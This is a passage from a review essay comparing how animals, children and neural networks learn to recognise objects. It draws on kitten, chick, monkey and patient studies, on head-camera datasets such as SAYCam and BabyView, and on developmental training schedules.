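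If a network calls a perturbed photograph of an elephant a clock, the answer is false on either account, but the accounts differ about what went wrong. If the perturbation adds a real pattern that normally accompanies clocks, the answer is a reasonable conclusion from planted evidence. If it adds an artefact, the error is more like that of the listener who misunderstands the horn. In either case, a pattern isn't meaningless just because people can't see it.

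Buckner proposes sorting non-robust features into types and finding out which network designs and training settings produce each type. A pattern that appears in many different kinds of network is less likely to be an artefact. The transfer of perturbations between networks is fairly weak evidence of this sort, because the networks usually have a lot in common.

### What moving an object adds

The question is whether the extra statistics a learner gets from interaction differ from those it could get by watching. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs with a cow and 100 without, and grass appears in 95 of the cow photographs and 50 of the others. A cow then appears in 66 per cent of the photographs with grass (95 of 145) and 9 per cent of those without (5 of 55). A program that answered "cow" whenever it detected grass, and "no cow" otherwise, would be right 72.5 per cent of the time without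 having learned anything about cows.

Now suppose that someone leads the cow to a new place before each photograph, flipping a coin to choose between grass and a road. About 50 of the 100 cow photographs will show grass, the same number as among the photographs without cows, so grass no longer helps to predict the label. To lower its loss, the network has to use something else, such as the cow.

A learner would get these photographs whether it led the cow around or watched a farmer do it. The correlation disappears because a coin toss decided where the cow stood, regardless of who tossed the coin.

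Passively watching an object from many viewpoints can also leave the correlation between the object and its surroundings intact. A camera that followed a cow would record it from every side, but mostly on grass, because cows go where there is grass. An intervention sets the cow's position regardless of what normally determines it. Acting on objects is not always an intervention in this sense. A toddler who uses her mug only at the kitchen table does not weaken the correlation between mugs and tables.

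Someone who intervenes has an advantage over an observer because she knows how she made her choices. If a farmer takes a cow onto a road only on sunny days, an observer who doesn't know this may think the road makes the cow look brighter. Smith and Gasser describe an experiment in which a ribbon connects an infant's ankle to a mobile hanging above her, so that kicking moves it. Infants as young as three months soon kick more than usual, and they often become angry when kicking stops working. An infant who kicks when she likes can more or less rule out a draught as the cause of the movement, because a draught is unlikely to match her timing, but one who only watched couldn't easily do so.

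This advantage concerns causes and may matter little for naming things. Moving objects around also can't separate every pair of cues. Leading a cow onto a road doesn't separate its shape from its texture, so a fine pattern in its coat could still predict the label. Seeing mugs with many different glazes would separate shape from texture, and a learner could do that without touching them.

### Two learners with the same images

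The decisive test compares two learners that receive the same images, only one of which produces them through its own actions. Suppose a robot picks up 50 mugs and turns them over while its camera records. A second robot, with an identical network and the same starting weights, keeps still and receives the recording. Researchers then test both networks on silhouettes, unusual viewpoints and cue-conflict images. If the two do equally well, action mattered only as a way of getting the images.

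If the robot that moved did better, there could be several reasons. For example, its network may have received a record of the arm's movements, which would show that a mug had turned by 90 degrees. A third robot could keep still and receive both the recording and the record of movements. If it and the robot that moved run the same ordinary program, with the same starting weights, inputs and training steps, their networks will end with the same weights, even though only one program controlled the arm. Any benefit of action to such a program must therefore come from the information it receives, including information about its own movements.

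The recording may also be more useful to the robot that made it than to the robot that watches it. The active robot could spend longer on the mugs that were hardest for its network, while the passive robot's network might learn more from different ones. Researchers could test this by letting a passive learner choose which recordings to watch next, so that it could select images but not change the objects.

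In studies of animals and people, researchers cannot guarantee that active and passive learners differ only in whether they interact with objects. A passive animal may be less attentive or alert, and could learn less for that reason alone. The choice of test also matters, because a learner that has handled mugs might be much better at picking one up by the handle but no better at naming its silhouette.

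## Animals and people with unusual visual or bodily experience

Studying animals and people with unusual experience tests what a learner needs more directly than comparing adults with networks does. An animal raised without some part of its usual experience still has the brain of its species. If it still develops an ability, the missing experience was not necessary for that ability. If the ability does not develop, the missing experience may be the reason, although deprivation can also harm an animal in other ways.

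Researchers can control what a chick sees from the moment it hatches, but with people they have to rely on conditions present from birth, such as cataracts or missing hands. These conditions usually bring other differences too. A child who was blind for ten years may also have missed school, and someone born without hands may have learned to do a great deal with her feet. The groups are often small, so one unusual person can change the result. Together, the studies bear on all four explanations of why people generalise well, but most directly on whether a learner has to act.

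### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether young animals have to move themselves to learn to use their sight. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked, and a mechanism pulled the other along. Both saw much the same changes, but only the walking kitten caused them. This is close to comparing a robot that turns mugs over with a second robot that receives the first robot's recording.

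Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-covered drop like the one many crawling infants refused to cross. The kittens that had walked distinguished the deep side from the shallow side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* reports that the riders also had trouble placing their paws by sight and judging distance. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

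These tests measured visually guided behaviour, not object recognition. A kitten that misplaces its paw on a ledge might still be able to tell a bowl from a ball, and might even see the drop normally. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* discusses the possibility that both kittens had the same visual experience, but the rider had no chance to learn which movements should go with it.

In a follow-up experiment, Held's team let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. A kitten using its walking eye passed the cliff test and stretched out its paws towards an approaching surface, but the same kitten failed both tests when using its riding eye. This shows that riding had not made the animals generally timid or weak. But they may have paid less attention during the rides, when only the riding eye was open.

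Other researchers had difficulty repeating the original result, and one team suspected that the riders had paid too little attention. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a motorised cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to distinguish depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to did not. The kittens therefore did not need to walk to learn this, but they were not entirely passive, since they could move their heads and some controlled the cart.

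Held found a similar advantage for active movement in adults. Participants looked at their hands through a prism that shifted everything to one side, and marked where the corners of a square appeared to be. They learned to correct for the shift when they moved their hand themselves, but not when an experimenter moved it. In another experiment, people adapted when they walked around but not when they rode in a wheelchair, even if they controlled the wheelchair themselves. They seem to have needed practice at the particular movement, since control over what they saw was evidently not enough. However, several later studies found as much adaptation with passive movement as with active movement, and some found adaptation with no movement.

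Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three claims about activity: that it makes learning easier, that it is a necessary cause of learning, and that it is part of what learning consists of. For depth perception, the toy car experiment fits the first claim best. The stronger claims are better supported for skills that are themselves movements, such as guiding a paw, but that support gives little reason to expect a passive learner to fail to recognise a silhouette.

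### Chicks that had seen only one object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, and researchers can control everything the chicks see. In 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object the chick saw was a virtual shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. The chick could look at the shape from different parts of the chamber, but couldn't touch it or see it from behind.

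Young chicks imprint on an object, becoming attached to it and staying close to it. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) used this behaviour to test object recognition in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, either from the original range of views or from one of 11 new ranges, and the other screen showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks were correct on 79 per cent of trials with the original views and 69 per cent with new ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

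The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angles at which the chick had originally seen its own object. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that, on most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore looked more like what the chick had seen before than its own object did. This made the test hard for a learner that only compares pixels.

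A chick can thus develop some view invariance, the ability to recognise an object from different viewpoints, without ever touching the object. Wood's experiment does not rule out a need for self-generated movement, because the chicks chose where to walk and look. It also does not show how much of the ability they learned during the week and how much they already had at hatching.

### Networks trained on what a chick would see

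Wood and colleagues then tested whether a network could learn the same thing from the same surroundings. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a moving virtual chick would see. Lee and colleagues collected 10,000 images for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks, and trained convolutional networks on them without labels. The networks that learned by matching altered versions of the same image did about as well as the chicks.

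This success might depend on the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which are stronger than those of vision transformers. The transformers in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) had to learn the spatial relations between image patches. Researchers generally expect networks with weaker biases to need more examples, so a transformer that learned from a single object would be stronger evidence against the claim that networks always need more data than animals.

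Pandey and colleagues trained their transformers to give similar internal numbers to images that followed one another within about 300 milliseconds. If s(t, k) is the similarity between the network's numbers for images t and k, the loss for image t is

loss = −log [ (e^(s(t, t+1)/0.5) + e^(s(t, t+2)/0.5)) / Σ e^(s(t, k)/0.5) ],

where the sum covers all the other images in the batch. For example, suppose that an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the next two frames and 0.1 to each of eight unrelated images. The loss is about 0.59. If training lowers the similarity to the unrelated images to −0.5, the loss falls to about 0.22.

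The team collected 80,000 images for each condition and trained transformers of four sizes. To test each network, they froze it and trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two objects apart from its internal numbers. All the transformers did at least as well as the chicks when the classifier had labelled examples from 11 of the 12 ranges of views, and roughly matched them when it had examples from only one. More images helped, but the larger transformers did not need more than the medium-sized ones. Convolutional networks trained in a similar way were 7.3 per cent better than these transformers, and 19.6 per cent better than another kind of transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of a video. Built-in assumptions may therefore help, but transformers learned this task without the ones built into convolutional networks.

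The networks had an advantage over the chicks because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of both objects, whereas the chicks saw only one object during the first week and nobody taught them to tell it from another. Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They trained a program to rebuild images of only the familiar object from the transformer's internal numbers, then counted an answer as correct if the program made a smaller error on that object than on the unfamiliar one. The score was 62.1 per cent, clearly better than guessing but below the chicks' average of about 70 per cent over all 12 ranges of views.

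The chicks may have had more data than the transformers or less, depending on whether repeated images count. If an animal learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds and sleeps half the time, it takes in about 430,000 images a day, or roughly 3 million in the first week. The transformers had only 80,000 different images but went through them 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations. The result weakens the general claim that networks need more data, at least for telling two objects apart, but it doesn't show that a network could learn hundreds of categories as efficiently as a child.

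The transformers learned passively, with no control over the virtual chick's movements. The team had already collected the images by having the chick walk to random places with its gaze fixed on the object, then turn its head at random. For this task, a passive learner could acquire a useful degree of view invariance from the changing views a moving body produces.

Pak and colleagues put 312 simulated agents in copies of the chamber and let each one control its own movements. All the chicks had imprinted on their object, but only 37 per cent of the agents did. When the object was shown from new views, 87 per cent of the chicks recognised it, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. Another 21 per cent of the agents tended to choose the wrong object, as a learner that compared images pixel by pixel would.

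Acting therefore doesn't guarantee good recognition, but the agents' failure doesn't show that controlling one's own movements is useless for learning to see. Their test was harder than the one for passive networks. An agent had to learn what the object looked like, develop a preference for being near it and work out how to get there, without a labelled classifier to help. The agents received internal rewards for seeing or predicting something novel, which may be a poor substitute for whatever draws a chick back to a familiar object. Their visual network also had only two layers.

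### Children who gained sight late

Project Prakash finds children in India who were born blind from treatable conditions such as cataracts, arranges surgery for them and studies how they learn to see. By 2013 it had screened more than 40,000 children and operated on over 400 (Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues, *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*, 2013).

More than three centuries ago, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a blind person who knew objects by touch would recognise them by sight if he suddenly gained it. Richard Held and his colleagues tested this with these children, almost fifty years after Held's experiment with the kittens. Immediately after gaining sight, the children could not recognise by sight an object they had felt, but some became proficient within a week.

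The initial failure is evidence against the claim that handling objects, without visual experience, is enough to learn to recognise them by sight. The children had handled cups and spoons for years and presumably knew what they were for, but they still couldn't recognise by sight an object they had felt. Their rapid progress may still have depended on what they had learned by touch, since a child who already knows the shape of a spoon only has to learn how that shape looks. During that week they could see and handle things at the same time, so the result doesn't show which kind of experience mattered most.

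Sinha and colleagues also report that motion was crucial in helping the children divide what they saw into separate objects. In a still view, the pattern on a mug might look like part of the tablecloth behind it. When the mug moves, its handle, rim and pattern move together while the cloth stays still. The children could then learn rules that also worked on still pictures. Spelke's experiments suggested that four-month-olds similarly rely on motion. These findings support the claim that richer data would help, but not the claim that learners have to move objects themselves.

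Researchers on the project have also proposed that starting with sharp vision is a disadvantage. Newborns have blurry vision, so they may have to begin with coarse patterns that extend over large parts of the view. A child who gains sight at ten starts with much sharper vision and might learn to rely on small details instead. The proposal is plausible, but children who have late surgery have also spent years without sight, so we can't tell from them whether the early sharpness or the lost years caused a later difficulty. Networks trained on images that go from blurred to sharp allow a more direct test.

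A small study in Ethiopia shows how hard it is to draw firm conclusions from such cases. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested eight children, only two of whom were born with cataracts in both eyes. These two boys, aged 11 and 13, felt wooden blocks inside an opaque bag and then chose the matching shape from two they could see. Four or five days after surgery, each was right in nine of ten trials, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about 1% of the time.

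This fits the finding that sight and touch become linked within days. But the team could not test the boys before or right after surgery, so the boys may have been able to match the shapes from the start. Both could detect a moving hand before their operations. A third boy, who was born with a cataract in one eye but had normal sharpness in the other, was right in only six of ten trials. He should have had years of practice at linking sight and touch, so his low score suggests that ten trials are too few to measure a child's ability reliably.

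The two boys recovered some visual abilities faster than others. Neither boy could combine the images from his two eyes to judge depth, whereas four of the five children who had recently lost sight in one eye through injury could. Maimon and colleagues suggest using this difference to identify children who have been blind since birth, because medical records are often incomplete and doctors may have only the parents' account.

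### People born without hands

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains why people born without hands are important for testing theories in which people understand objects by simulating actions. If a task requires simulations built from experience with hands, people born without them should find it harder. If they do as well as others, the task does not require such simulations.

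In most people, pictures of hands and pictures of tools activate overlapping parts of the visual areas, possibly because people use hands and tools together. In 2017, Ella Striem-Amit, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this explanation by scanning five people born without hands. They found the usual overlap in four of them and concluded that this organisation largely reflects inherited connections in the brain and does not require experience of using hands.

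This is good evidence against the claim that visual areas need experience of grasping with hands to develop their usual responses to tools. It is weaker evidence against a need for interaction in general, because the participants used tools with their feet and had seen other people use their hands throughout their lives. The scans measured brain activity, so they don't show whether someone would recognise an unfamiliar tool from an odd angle.

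Using artificial limbs does seem to change some visual responses to them. Van den Heiligenberg, Orlov and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, scanned 32 people with one hand, half of whom had been born that way, while they looked at pictures of hands, objects and artificial limbs. People who used an artificial limb more in daily life had stronger responses to pictures of artificial limbs in the visual areas that respond to hands. The correlation between daily use and response was 0.52 for their own limb and 0.51 for someone else's working one, which might be a hook that looked nothing like a hand. The correlation did not depend on whether they were born without the hand or lost it later.

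The team also asked people with two hands how often they saw a friend, relative or client use an artificial limb. Among these 21 people, the correlation between how often they saw this and their brain's response to working artificial limbs was only 0.03. This suggests that using a limb has an effect that watching does not. But the users probably also had more intensive visual experience, since artificial limbs provide little sense of touch and people have to watch what they are doing. The study was also correlational, so people whose brains responded more strongly to artificial limbs may simply have found them easier to use.

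Limb use has clearer effects in the brain areas for touch and movement. People born with one hand have a weaker representation of the missing hand there, according to *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation*. *Deprivation-related and use-dependent plasticity go hand in hand* reports that they rely more on their shorter arm, and that moving it produces unusually strong activity in the missing hand's area. In people who lost a hand later and came to rely on the remaining one, moving that hand has the same effect. Limb loss may also slightly affect vision. *Peri-hand space representation in the absence of a hand* (Maimon-Mor, Johansen-Berg and Makin, 2017) mentions earlier evidence of a mild bias against the side of the missing hand when judging space.

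The evidence as a whole suggests that people can form visual concepts of tools without handling them with their hands. Using a limb may still adjust visual responses that already exist.

### Category rules that monkeys can learn

Monkeys move around and handle objects, but they have no language. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested which categories three adult rhesus monkeys could learn from pictures. The monkeys dragged each picture on a touchscreen to one of two boxes and got juice if they chose correctly. They had to work out the rule from these rewards. They completed about 315,000 trials over 26 tasks and subtasks.

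The monkeys learned most of the rules in only a few days. When they had to separate animate from inanimate things, they got about 90 per cent of the training pictures right within four to six days. Their mistakes were often on unusual examples, such as a coiled snake, or a roast chicken that counted as inanimate food.

As with Goodman's emeralds, the training pictures can fit more than one rule. In *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on the study, Wang (2026) gives the example of a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be birds versus fish, or things that fly versus things that swim. Only a new case, such as a penguin, shows which rule an animal has learned.

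Zhang and colleagues trained the monkeys on 100 photographs for each of three rules and tested them on 1,500 to 3,600 new ones. The monkeys did about as well on kinds of object missing from the training photographs as on familiar kinds. They could also sort cartoons and silhouettes into animate and inanimate, and could still separate mammals from other animals after the team distorted the texture of the fur. When the team instead assigned whole categories to two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly.

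The results differed for two rules that depend on knowing how people use objects or where the objects come from. One rule separated objects related to fire, such as lighters, from objects related to water, such as taps. The other separated objects from Western culture, such as Easter eggs, from those from Eastern culture, such as mooncakes.

| Rule, tested on new pictures | Monkeys | Networks trained on images alone | People |
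|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, natural or artificial, mammal or not | 75–93% | over 90% | nearly perfect |
| Related to fire or to water | 46–64% | 53–75% | nearly perfect |
| Western or Eastern | no better than guessing | 46–60% | nearly perfect |

CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions, did better than chance on both difficult rules. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' successes and failures were more like those of networks trained without text, while people's were more like those of CLIP and a similar system. Most of the networks trained without text had still learned from ImageNet's labels, which are human categories.

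The monkeys' success doesn't show that having a body helped them. Networks could learn the same rules from photographs, so the photographs contained enough information. Zhang and colleagues also avoid claiming that the monkeys have a concept of "animate" or "mammal".

The monkeys' failures show that having a body and general experience of handling things is not enough to learn every category that people find easy. CLIP's better results suggest that language can help with some of these categories, even in a system that has never handled anything. But these monkeys grew up in a laboratory and had probably never lit a lighter or turned on a tap, so they may have failed because they lacked experience with these objects, rather than because they lacked words. Monkeys that had used some of the objects could provide a better test, at least for the rule about fire and water.

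## Networks trained on what infants see

Wood and colleagues could copy a chick's surroundings in a video-game engine because those surroundings contained only one object. A child's home is too complicated to copy, but a small camera on the child's head can record much of what she sees. Researchers can then train a network on the recording, using a general learning method with no built-in knowledge of objects. Much like the kitten that rode on the carousel, the network has no control over the views it receives, which the child's movements produced.

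If a network trained on recordings of what a child sees came to recognise objects as well as a child does, that would count against the claim that learners have to control what they see. However, Orhan and Lake (2023) point out in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* that the child's own behaviour has already given the recording some structure. A passive network might learn well from it only because the child did the exploring.

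### Recordings from head cameras

Much of this research uses SAYCam, a collection of videos from three children known as S, A and Y. Each child wore a camera, usually for an hour or two a week.

| Child | Age in months | Hours of video |
|---|---|---|
| S | 6 to 30 | 194 |
| A | 8 to 31 | 141 |
| Y | 7 to 24 | 137 |

A newer collection, BabyView, has sharper video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. Its 2025 version contains 863 hours of video, with 673 hours of speech.

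These recordings cover only a small part of a childhood. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day sees as much in about 40 days as all of SAYCam contains, and by the age of four or five has seen roughly 100 times as much as the camera recorded for S. SAYCam's video is also fairly low-resolution, at 640 by 480 pixels, and it blurs when the child moves.

The recordings also leave out much of what happens when a child plays. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) mention two missing elements, the child's control of her own body, which lets her choose what to see, and the feel of objects in her hands. A recording may show a hand turning a mug, but a network trained on it gets no data on the decision to turn the mug or the pressure of the handle. SAYCam does include sound, but the first networks trained on it used only the images.

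### Object recognition from one child's recordings

The 2020 study cut a child's recordings into episodes of just under five minutes and trained a convolutional network to identify which episode each frame came from. Within an episode, the room and the objects in it often stay the same while the child's viewpoint changes from second to second. A network can therefore do well by learning features that remain stable when the viewpoint changes.

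The team then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its activations, using labelled frames from 26 categories in child S's surroundings. The classifier did well, sometimes better than one based on a network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on A's or Y's recordings also did well on S's surroundings, so they had learned more than the look of one home. However, when the classifier identified a cat, it usually relied on an area larger than the cat, which suggests that it also used the background.

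Orhan and Lake ran a harder comparison with nine tests, including ImageNet, pictures of isolated objects and the suite of 17 out-of-distribution sets. They trained vision transformers without labels and scored each network relative to one trained the same way on all of ImageNet. If the ImageNet network got 80 per cent on a test and another got 56 per cent, the second network's relative score would be 70.

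| Training material | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| All three SAYCam children | 70.2 |
| Child S | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A | 66.5 |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
| Child Y | 64.5 |
| None | 18.6 |

Passive learning from one child's recordings therefore produced a good part of the ability that ImageNet produces. But at five frames a second, S's recordings supplied about 3.5 million images, and the network learned only about as much from them as from 130,000 ImageNet photographs. This is evidence against the idea that a child's views are more informative per image than photographs, at least for a network that processes every frame separately. The children's recordings also had no clear advantage over adults' recordings, so these tests found no sign that a child's exploration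 gives her views a structure that is especially good for learning.

The networks trained on head-camera video were also more sensitive to the background than the one trained on all of ImageNet. They did comparatively badly on one of the nine tests, which shows 50 objects against backgrounds the classifier has not seen. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet were also more sensitive to the background, so the problem isn't limited to head-camera video. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network has to see objects against many different backgrounds to learn to separate the two. A child's cot is nearly always in the same bedroom, and even 200 hours of video from all angles would rarely show it anywhere else.

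Orhan and Lake conclude that some of the inborn principles psychologists have proposed may be unnecessary, because a network trained with a general method learned to group pictures into broad categories and to locate objects roughly. They leave open whether more data alone would give a network a human understanding of objects. A second kind of network, trained to fill in the lower half of a picture from the upper half, usually got the colour and rough outline right but was poor at details such as a dog's legs.

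### Using the order of the frames

Part of the inefficiency came from treating a recording as separate pictures. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained a network on clips of about four seconds from child S's recordings. The program cut each clip into small blocks of space and time, hid 90 per cent of them, and trained the network to fill them in. To restore a hidden mug, the network can use the frames before and after, so it benefits from learning how things move and change shape as the view changes. A second network of the same design learned to fill in missing parts of single frames from the same recordings.

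The team then gave both networks some further training on labelled photographs, 25 or 26 for each ImageNet category.

| Training on child S's recordings | ImageNet | 17 out-of-distribution sets |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 57% | 30% |
| Clips | 69% | 34% |

The network trained on clips had an especially large advantage on pictures restyled as paintings (12 percentage points) and on sketches (9 points). Its advantage on silhouettes was 4 points. Paintings and sketches disrupt texture and silhouettes remove it, so this network may have relied more on shape. Both networks received the same recordings, so the improvement came from a training task that used the continuity between frames. However, the single-frame version hid 80 per cent of the picture instead of 90, which could account for some of the difference.

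More video might help further. The team also tested whether networks could recognise actions, such as pouring something until it overflows, after training on 50 labelled clips of each action. Accuracy rose steadily as they increased the amount of S's video from about 12 minutes to 194 hours. If the trend continued, 100 times as much video would add over 30 percentage points. On that trend, combining video from all three children, which gives 2.4 times as much as S's alone, should have added about 6 points, but the network trained on all three did no better. Orhan and colleagues suspect that dark, poor-quality clips from the other two children were responsible, but until someone tests this, the 100-fold extrapolation is a guess.

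### Learning words from what parents say

Head-camera recordings with sound can also test whether a passive learner could learn the names of things. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one SAYCam child's recordings, using the same training method as CLIP. In *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Lin, Rust and colleagues credit them with showing that a network can learn to link words with objects from an infant's natural experience, but say it is still uncertain how robust and general this learning is.

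Lin and colleagues' own results are much less encouraging. They trained networks from scratch on each of four collections: BabyView, recordings from adults' head cameras, instructional videos and captioned photographs. They made the numbers of pictures and utterances roughly comparable. One kind of network learned to match pictures with words, as CLIP does, while continuing self-supervised training on pictures and text separately. The other learned to write captions.

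The main test has about 3,700 questions in ten tasks, two on nouns and adjectives and eight on grammar, such as whether a sentence fits a picture. The team drew the words, which range from rare to common, from each network's own training material, so that a network would not fail just because a word was missing from its training. Random guessing would get half the questions right.

The team also measured how well the words in each collection fit the pictures. They used an existing version of CLIP to score the similarity between each utterance and what the camera showed at that moment, then shuffled the utterances and scored them again. If P is the distribution of scores for the real pairs and Q is the distribution for the shuffled ones, the alignment is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

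alignment = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and D(P‖M) is the sum of P log₂(P/M) over all possible scores. The result is 0 if real pairs score no differently from shuffled ones, and 1 if their scores never overlap. Suppose scores could only be high or low, and 63 per cent of real pairs scored high compared with 50 per cent of shuffled ones. The alignment would be about 0.012, which is the value for BabyView.

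| Training material | Alignment | Matching network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The networks trained on infants' recordings scored close to chance, while existing models trained on much larger web collections scored between 79 and 93 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to weak alignment between what infants see and what they hear. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may say "careful" when a toddler picks up a mug, or ask about lunch.

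To test this explanation, they shuffled the captions of an increasing share of the photographs. The matching network's score fell from 66.5 per cent to 65.9 with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6 with half, 61.2 with three-quarters and 48.8 with all of them. Poor alignment can therefore cause such a failure, but even with three-quarters of its captions wrong, the network scored well above the one trained on BabyView. Parents' speech would have to fit the scene very rarely for poor alignment to be the whole explanation. The low alignment scores are consistent with that, but CLIP, which learned from web pictures, may fail to recognise some of what a head camera shows, which would make the speech seem less relevant than it is.

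The pictures probably contributed too. On object recognition tests, the matching network's image encoder scored about 51 when trained on BabyView and about 66 when trained on the captioned photographs. The learning method also matters, since shuffling three-quarters of the captions lowered the captioning network's performance almost to chance.

Training the networks with words also did little to improve their vision. When Lin and colleagues compared the image encoders before and after this training, they often found them somewhat worse afterwards, especially at object recognition. This counts against a simple version of the idea that hearing names teaches a learner to see categories, although a child may use names in ways that these networks can't.

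The team suggests several remedies, including linking words to particular parts of a picture, allowing for speech about earlier or upcoming events, and using pointing and where people look. Another is to connect words with actions and their effects. Only this last remedy gives action a special role, and even then the learner might be able to watch someone else act rather than act itself.

### Imitating the development of infants' sight

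A head camera also records sharper, more colourful pictures than a young infant sees. Infants start with blurry vision, weak sensitivity to contrast and little colour vision. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether starting with poor vision is useful. They used measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 to alter ordinary labelled photographs during training.

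The first alteration is blur. Opticians describe sharpness of sight by a fraction, where 20/20 is normal and 20/600 means seeing from 20 feet what others can see from 600. For an image w pixels wide and a fraction x, the program spreads each point over neighbouring pixels with a standard deviation of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x).

For an image 224 pixels wide, this is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

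The second alteration lowers sensitivity to contrast. A program can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with its own strength. Early in training, Lu and colleagues removed every wave with a strength below

threshold = Pβ(1 − C),

where P is the strength of the strongest wave in the image, C is contrast sensitivity at the simulated age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. If β is 0.0001 and C is zero, the program removes all waves with less than a ten-thousandth of the strength of the strongest. The threshold falls as C rises, and a further adjustment lowers it later in development.

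The third alteration mixes the picture with a grey version of itself, leaving more colour at later ages. In an intermediate version of the schedule, each pass through the photographs represented two months of life, so the pictures reached adult quality after 150 of the 300 passes.

A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34 per cent. With a fast schedule of four months per pass, its shape bias was 70 per cent and its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 63 to 65 per cent. An intermediate schedule raised shape bias to 83 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A slow schedule of one month per pass raised shape bias to 90 per cent, about the same as in four-year-olds.

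These results depend partly on tuning. The measurements of infants don't determine β or the speed of the schedule, so Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a smaller collection and chose three after seeing how they affected accuracy and shape bias. Those settings also worked on two larger collections, and the intermediate one raised shape bias in eight other network designs. But the cue-conflict images were the same throughout, and the close match to human scores is less impressive than it would be without tuning.

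Better evidence comes from a test that hides the outline of an object, such as a guitar, in the layout of a scene, such as a forest or a market. Viewers have to combine parts that lie far apart to see the object, which people do easily. The network with the slow schedule identified 36 per cent of the hidden objects, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21 per cent for the best of three multimodal models of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures identified 14 per cent, despite its strong shape bias. The network thus seems to have learned something about whole shapes from the infant-like schedule that networks don't learn from restyled pictures, though it still missed nearly two-thirds of the objects.

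### Robustness, and which changes matter

The network with the intermediate schedule was also more robust to 16 kinds of distortion. At high levels of distortion, it was about twice as accurate as a standard network on noisy, blurred and bad-weather pictures, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with faults such as heavy compression. As blur increased, its accuracy fell roughly as people's did.

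Its gain in resistance to adversarial perturbations was more modest, and the network remained far from people's ability to ignore them. When projected gradient descent could change each number in an image by up to 0.001, its accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the standard network. That limit is about a quarter of one brightness step, and some 30 times smaller than the 8/255 often used to test robust networks. Lu and colleagues also count several kinds of random noise as attacks, but such noise is not computed to change a network's answer. Adversarial training protected well against the computed attacks and less well against the noise.

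To find out which alteration mattered, the team trained networks with each one separately and in every combination.

| Alterations to the photographs | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Blur | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast had a much larger effect than blur, the focus of earlier work, and it also contributed most to robustness. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves carry most of an object's overall structure, while weak ones often carry texture, so removing the weak waves leaves a network with little texture to learn from. If that is the reason, the schedule works much like the colour distortion and noise that Hermann and colleagues used, and a designer could have found it without thinking about infants.

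The order of the stages also has some effect. When the team shuffled the simulated ages, the network made fewer choices based on shape, especially in the middle and later parts of training. So an early period of poor vision seems to be better than the same amount spread throughout training.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tested order more thoroughly, using video without labels. Their first networks learned from clips in which the camera circles everyday objects. Over five stages, the pictures changed from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp. The team also trained the networks for temporal continuity, which meant giving similar internal numbers to neighbouring frames, about 36 degrees apart. They called the combination CATDiet, for colour, acuity and temporality. They measured robustness by a normalised error rate on 15 kinds of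 corrupted picture, where lower is better.

| Ingredients | Error on corrupted pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Colour schedule | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| Blur schedule | 86.9% | 55.8% |
| Continuity | 86.2% | 60.9% |
| All three | 72.0% | 72.9% |

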